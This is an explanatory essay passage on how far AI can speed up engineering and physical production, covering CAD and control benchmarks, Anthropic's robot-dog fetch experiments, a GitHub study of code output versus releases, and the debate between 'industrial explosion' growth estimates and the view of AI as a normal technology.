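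A written description is a little closer than a finished shape to what a designer starts from. *Text2CAD-Bench* (Wang, Meng et al., 2026) tested models from late 2025 on 600 objects, describing each one both by its appearance and by the steps needed to draw it. Given a description of a part's appearance, GPT-5.2 failed to produce a valid shape for 11% of the simplest parts and 68% of the most advanced, even with three retries. A specialised program failed for only 2% of the advanced parts, but its shapes had almost nothing in common with the right ones. The descriptions also gave every dimension, so a person had already made the difficult decisions. Each task was a single solid part, so the benchmark did not measure how well AI copes with coupling.

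Scores like these go out of date quickly. The benchmark described in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (2026) went through three versions between May and September 2026. Other recent tests ask more of a design than the right shape:

- *CADEngBench* (2026) checks whether a part still works after someone changes a dimension, how it responds to simulated loads and whether joints move correctly.
- *RealCADBench* (2026) includes assemblies as well as single parts, based on industrial design tasks.
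- *SimuVerity* (2026) has 101 tasks in ten engineering fields and separates simulation models that meet their requirements from those that merely run.
- *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) uses simulation to check designs in nine fields, including robotics.

All of this checking happens on a computer. A bracket could pass every test and still crack in use, for the reasons Whitney gave.

AI has similar strengths and weaknesses in control engineering, where engineers write the rules that keep a motor or an aircraft steady. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (2025) reports that existing AI agents could adjust the settings of standard controllers and run existing solvers, but could not turn informal requirements into a new optimisation problem and still guarantee that the result was safe to rely on.

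### Cases from working engineers

Well-documented cases in which AI shortened the development of a whole machine are hard to find. The NASA engineer Ryan McClelland has used AI-assisted software to design individual parts, such as lightweight brackets. He said in 2023 that the software could produce a design in an hour or two, and that a finished prototype could be ready in as little as a week. Faster software would therefore save at most an hour or two of that week.

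Some of the delay in large projects comes from how people share and record information rather than from design. Shefa and Topcu (2025), in *What is the Return on Investment of Digital Engineering*, studied a US Navy team that plans changes to equipment already in service. Its projects ran late because people passed information along by hand, started with incomplete requirements and lacked up-to-date records of the equipment. In a simulation of the same process with everyone working from shared digital models, the median project took half as long, but the time saved ranged from about 14% to 89% depending on the kind of task.

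This estimate is hypothetical, covers only preliminary design and does not involve AI. It is useful here mainly because it shows where engineers lose time. An AI that keeps records up to date might help such a team more than an AI that draws parts quickly.

### Programming a robot dog

The most direct experiments on AI and robot programming come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly divided eight Anthropic researchers, none of them roboticists, into two teams and asked each to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, and that team took about half as long on the tasks that both teams finished. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a computer to the robot's sensors. The other team believed some wrong advice on the Internet and needed a hint. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

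Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, a follow-up report, gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were:

| Who did the work | Total time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

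Opus was about 19 times as fast as the better team, but it also failed to fetch the ball. It could steer the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the push well enough to get the ball there. Since Opus never finished, we can't calculate a speedup for the whole job.

Anthropic was testing its own product against two small teams of beginners, and a researcher with more robotics experience did manage to program the fetch. Nobody had to design or repair hardware. The result is still impressive for a model that Anthropic had not specifically trained for robotics, and it suggests that getting an unfamiliar robot running could soon take very little time.

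### Much more code, few more releases

Software shows what can happen when AI speeds up one stage of a longer process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. They compared people who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The cumulative effect of three generations of tools became smaller at each step towards a finished product:

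| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Changes submitted for review | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%. In the bottleneck formula, a 2.8-fold gain in one stage produces a 1.3-fold gain overall if that stage makes up about 36% of the work.

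Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which one input can partly replace another. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. An elasticity of 0 would mean the two are needed in fixed proportions. At any value below 1, even unlimited AI output gives only a limited gain, because people still have to review the code and decide what to release.

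The number of new apps also rose in most of the app stores studied, but total use of new apps did not. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had not found them yet, and the data don't show which.

Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software. For machines, more of the gain could easily be lost before release, since a software company can release a program without making moulds or waiting for a crash test. But the bottleneck can ease as AI improves. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and agents that write and edit code alongside the developer added another 20%. AI that reviews code reliably would raise them further, and robots that run laboratory tests could speed up a later stage of hardware development.

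### The industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argued in 2025 that AI and robots could eventually remove the human bottleneck from production altogether. Robots would build factories, the factories would build more robots, and output would grow exponentially. Forethought calls this an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, it has three stages:

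1. AI directs human workers, so that people without much training can do skilled work.
2. Robots and automated factories build copies of themselves without human labour.
3. Machines assemble products atom by atom.

Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week and the limits natural resources would set. The shortest times are very speculative, especially if they depend on the third stage, because nobody has built a general-purpose factory that works with single atoms.

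In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes a more modest estimate that doesn't rely on new technology. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017 and the equipment and buildings they used. He estimates that if robots did all the work and industry reinvested everything it made, output would double about every year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction time.

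A simplified version with a single industry shows where such a number comes from. The yearly growth rate is

g = (1 − a)/b − δ

- a is the value of the materials, parts and energy used up in making a dollar's worth of output.
- b is the value of the equipment and buildings needed to make a dollar's worth of output per year.
- δ is the share of the equipment and buildings that wears out each year.

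With the illustrative round numbers a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, output grows at a continuous rate of 73% a year and doubles in about 11 months. Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume most of what it makes and extra factories would have no workers. Binder estimates that the automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

According to Binder, robots and chips would be such a small part of this economy that even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly slow it. Slow robots would therefore be tolerable, since a factory could buy more of them. Unreliable robots would be a bigger problem if their mistakes stopped the expensive machines around them. In the simplified formula, halving the output from the same equipment doubles b and raises the doubling time from 11 months to more than two years. Cutting the output to a quarter raises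 it to more than six years.

Growth would also start slowly. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, because there are few robots and too few machine tools to make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

His main assumption is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. He says current systems are not close to it. He argues that an AI that could do every remote job would also have the skills to control a robot, because some of those jobs require spatial reasoning and quick reactions. He also doesn't think hands are a serious obstacle, because amputees have farmed and welded with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. This is a good reply to Rodney Brooks's argument about touch, but an incomplete one, because the user can feel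 some of the force through the cable.

An industrial explosion would produce many more machines, but not necessarily better ones. Binder's calculation holds technology at its 2017 level. In practice, experience in making the machines would bring some improvement. If the total number of robots ever made doubled every year, and each doubling cut their cost by 20% (a progress ratio of 80%), their cost would fall by 20% a year and halve about every three years. That is twice the annual rate at which quality-adjusted industrial robot prices fell between 1990 and 2005, but slower than Moore's law.

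### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower process. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they argue that AI's economic and social effects will unfold "on the timescale of decades". They distinguish three steps that people often confuse. In an example from the review site Jotwell, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

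Progress in the first step doesn't guarantee progress in the others. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which have the same title as the essay, Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products and says that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. For example, a company can't tell from an overlap score on a CAD benchmark how many weeks the model would save.

Safety also limits how fast developers can improve machines that can hurt people. They have to run a machine in the real world to find its rare failures, but they can't safely put thousands of machines into use until they have found most of those failures. Narayanan and Kapoor use self-driving cars as an example. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, and that their argument holds even if AI systems learn to improve themselves.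 An AI that was a brilliant engineer would still need a year to find out how a gearbox wears over a year of normal use, unless it had a reliable way to speed up the test.

Some critics think the essay underestimates what would be new about AI. For instance, oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the essay doesn't take seriously enough the changes superintelligent AI could bring.

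Binder says slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years, which matters little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects companies to hire AI workers much as they hire skilled employees, without reorganising everything around a new machine. Regulation might not stop the growth either, because a country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than one that banned them. Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth*, which introduces an interview with him, says his estimate of roughly yearly doubling holds even under heavy regulation.

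His reply to the bottleneck argument is that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining one. This is the development-cycle formula with s = 0.95 and a very large m. The argument works for tasks that more people can finish sooner, such as inspecting parts, but not for a durability test that takes a year however many people watch it. Former warehouse workers also can't quickly become certification engineers.

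But physical testing limits the production of robots much less than it limits their improvement. Once engineers have developed a working robot, a factory can build a million copies without repeating the development cycle. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies most strongly before such a robot exists and when it has to learn a new kind of job.

### Can AI learn physical work before doing it?

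The two sides differ most over whether an AI can become good at physical work before it has done much of it. Binder assumes that an AGI could do a factory job as well as a skilled employee from the start, and the fast growth then follows from production data that few people dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think reliability comes largely from use, so each new setting needs its own slow round of trials and corrections.

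The evidence so far is mixed. Opus 4.7 got an unfamiliar robot working within minutes, which supports Binder's view, but it failed at the one task where it had to keep adjusting to a moving object. Self-driving cars needed many years of practice on real roads, although their developers began with far weaker AI than is available now. In independent tests, robots still do much worse at tasks their makers haven't prepared them for.

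An industrial explosion remains possible even if robots have to learn on the job, because they can share what they learn. A company can copy an improved program to every compatible robot overnight, without the teaching that each new human worker needs. The speed of learning would then depend on how many robots were already at work, which would depend on whether the early, clumsy ones were useful enough for anyone to buy.
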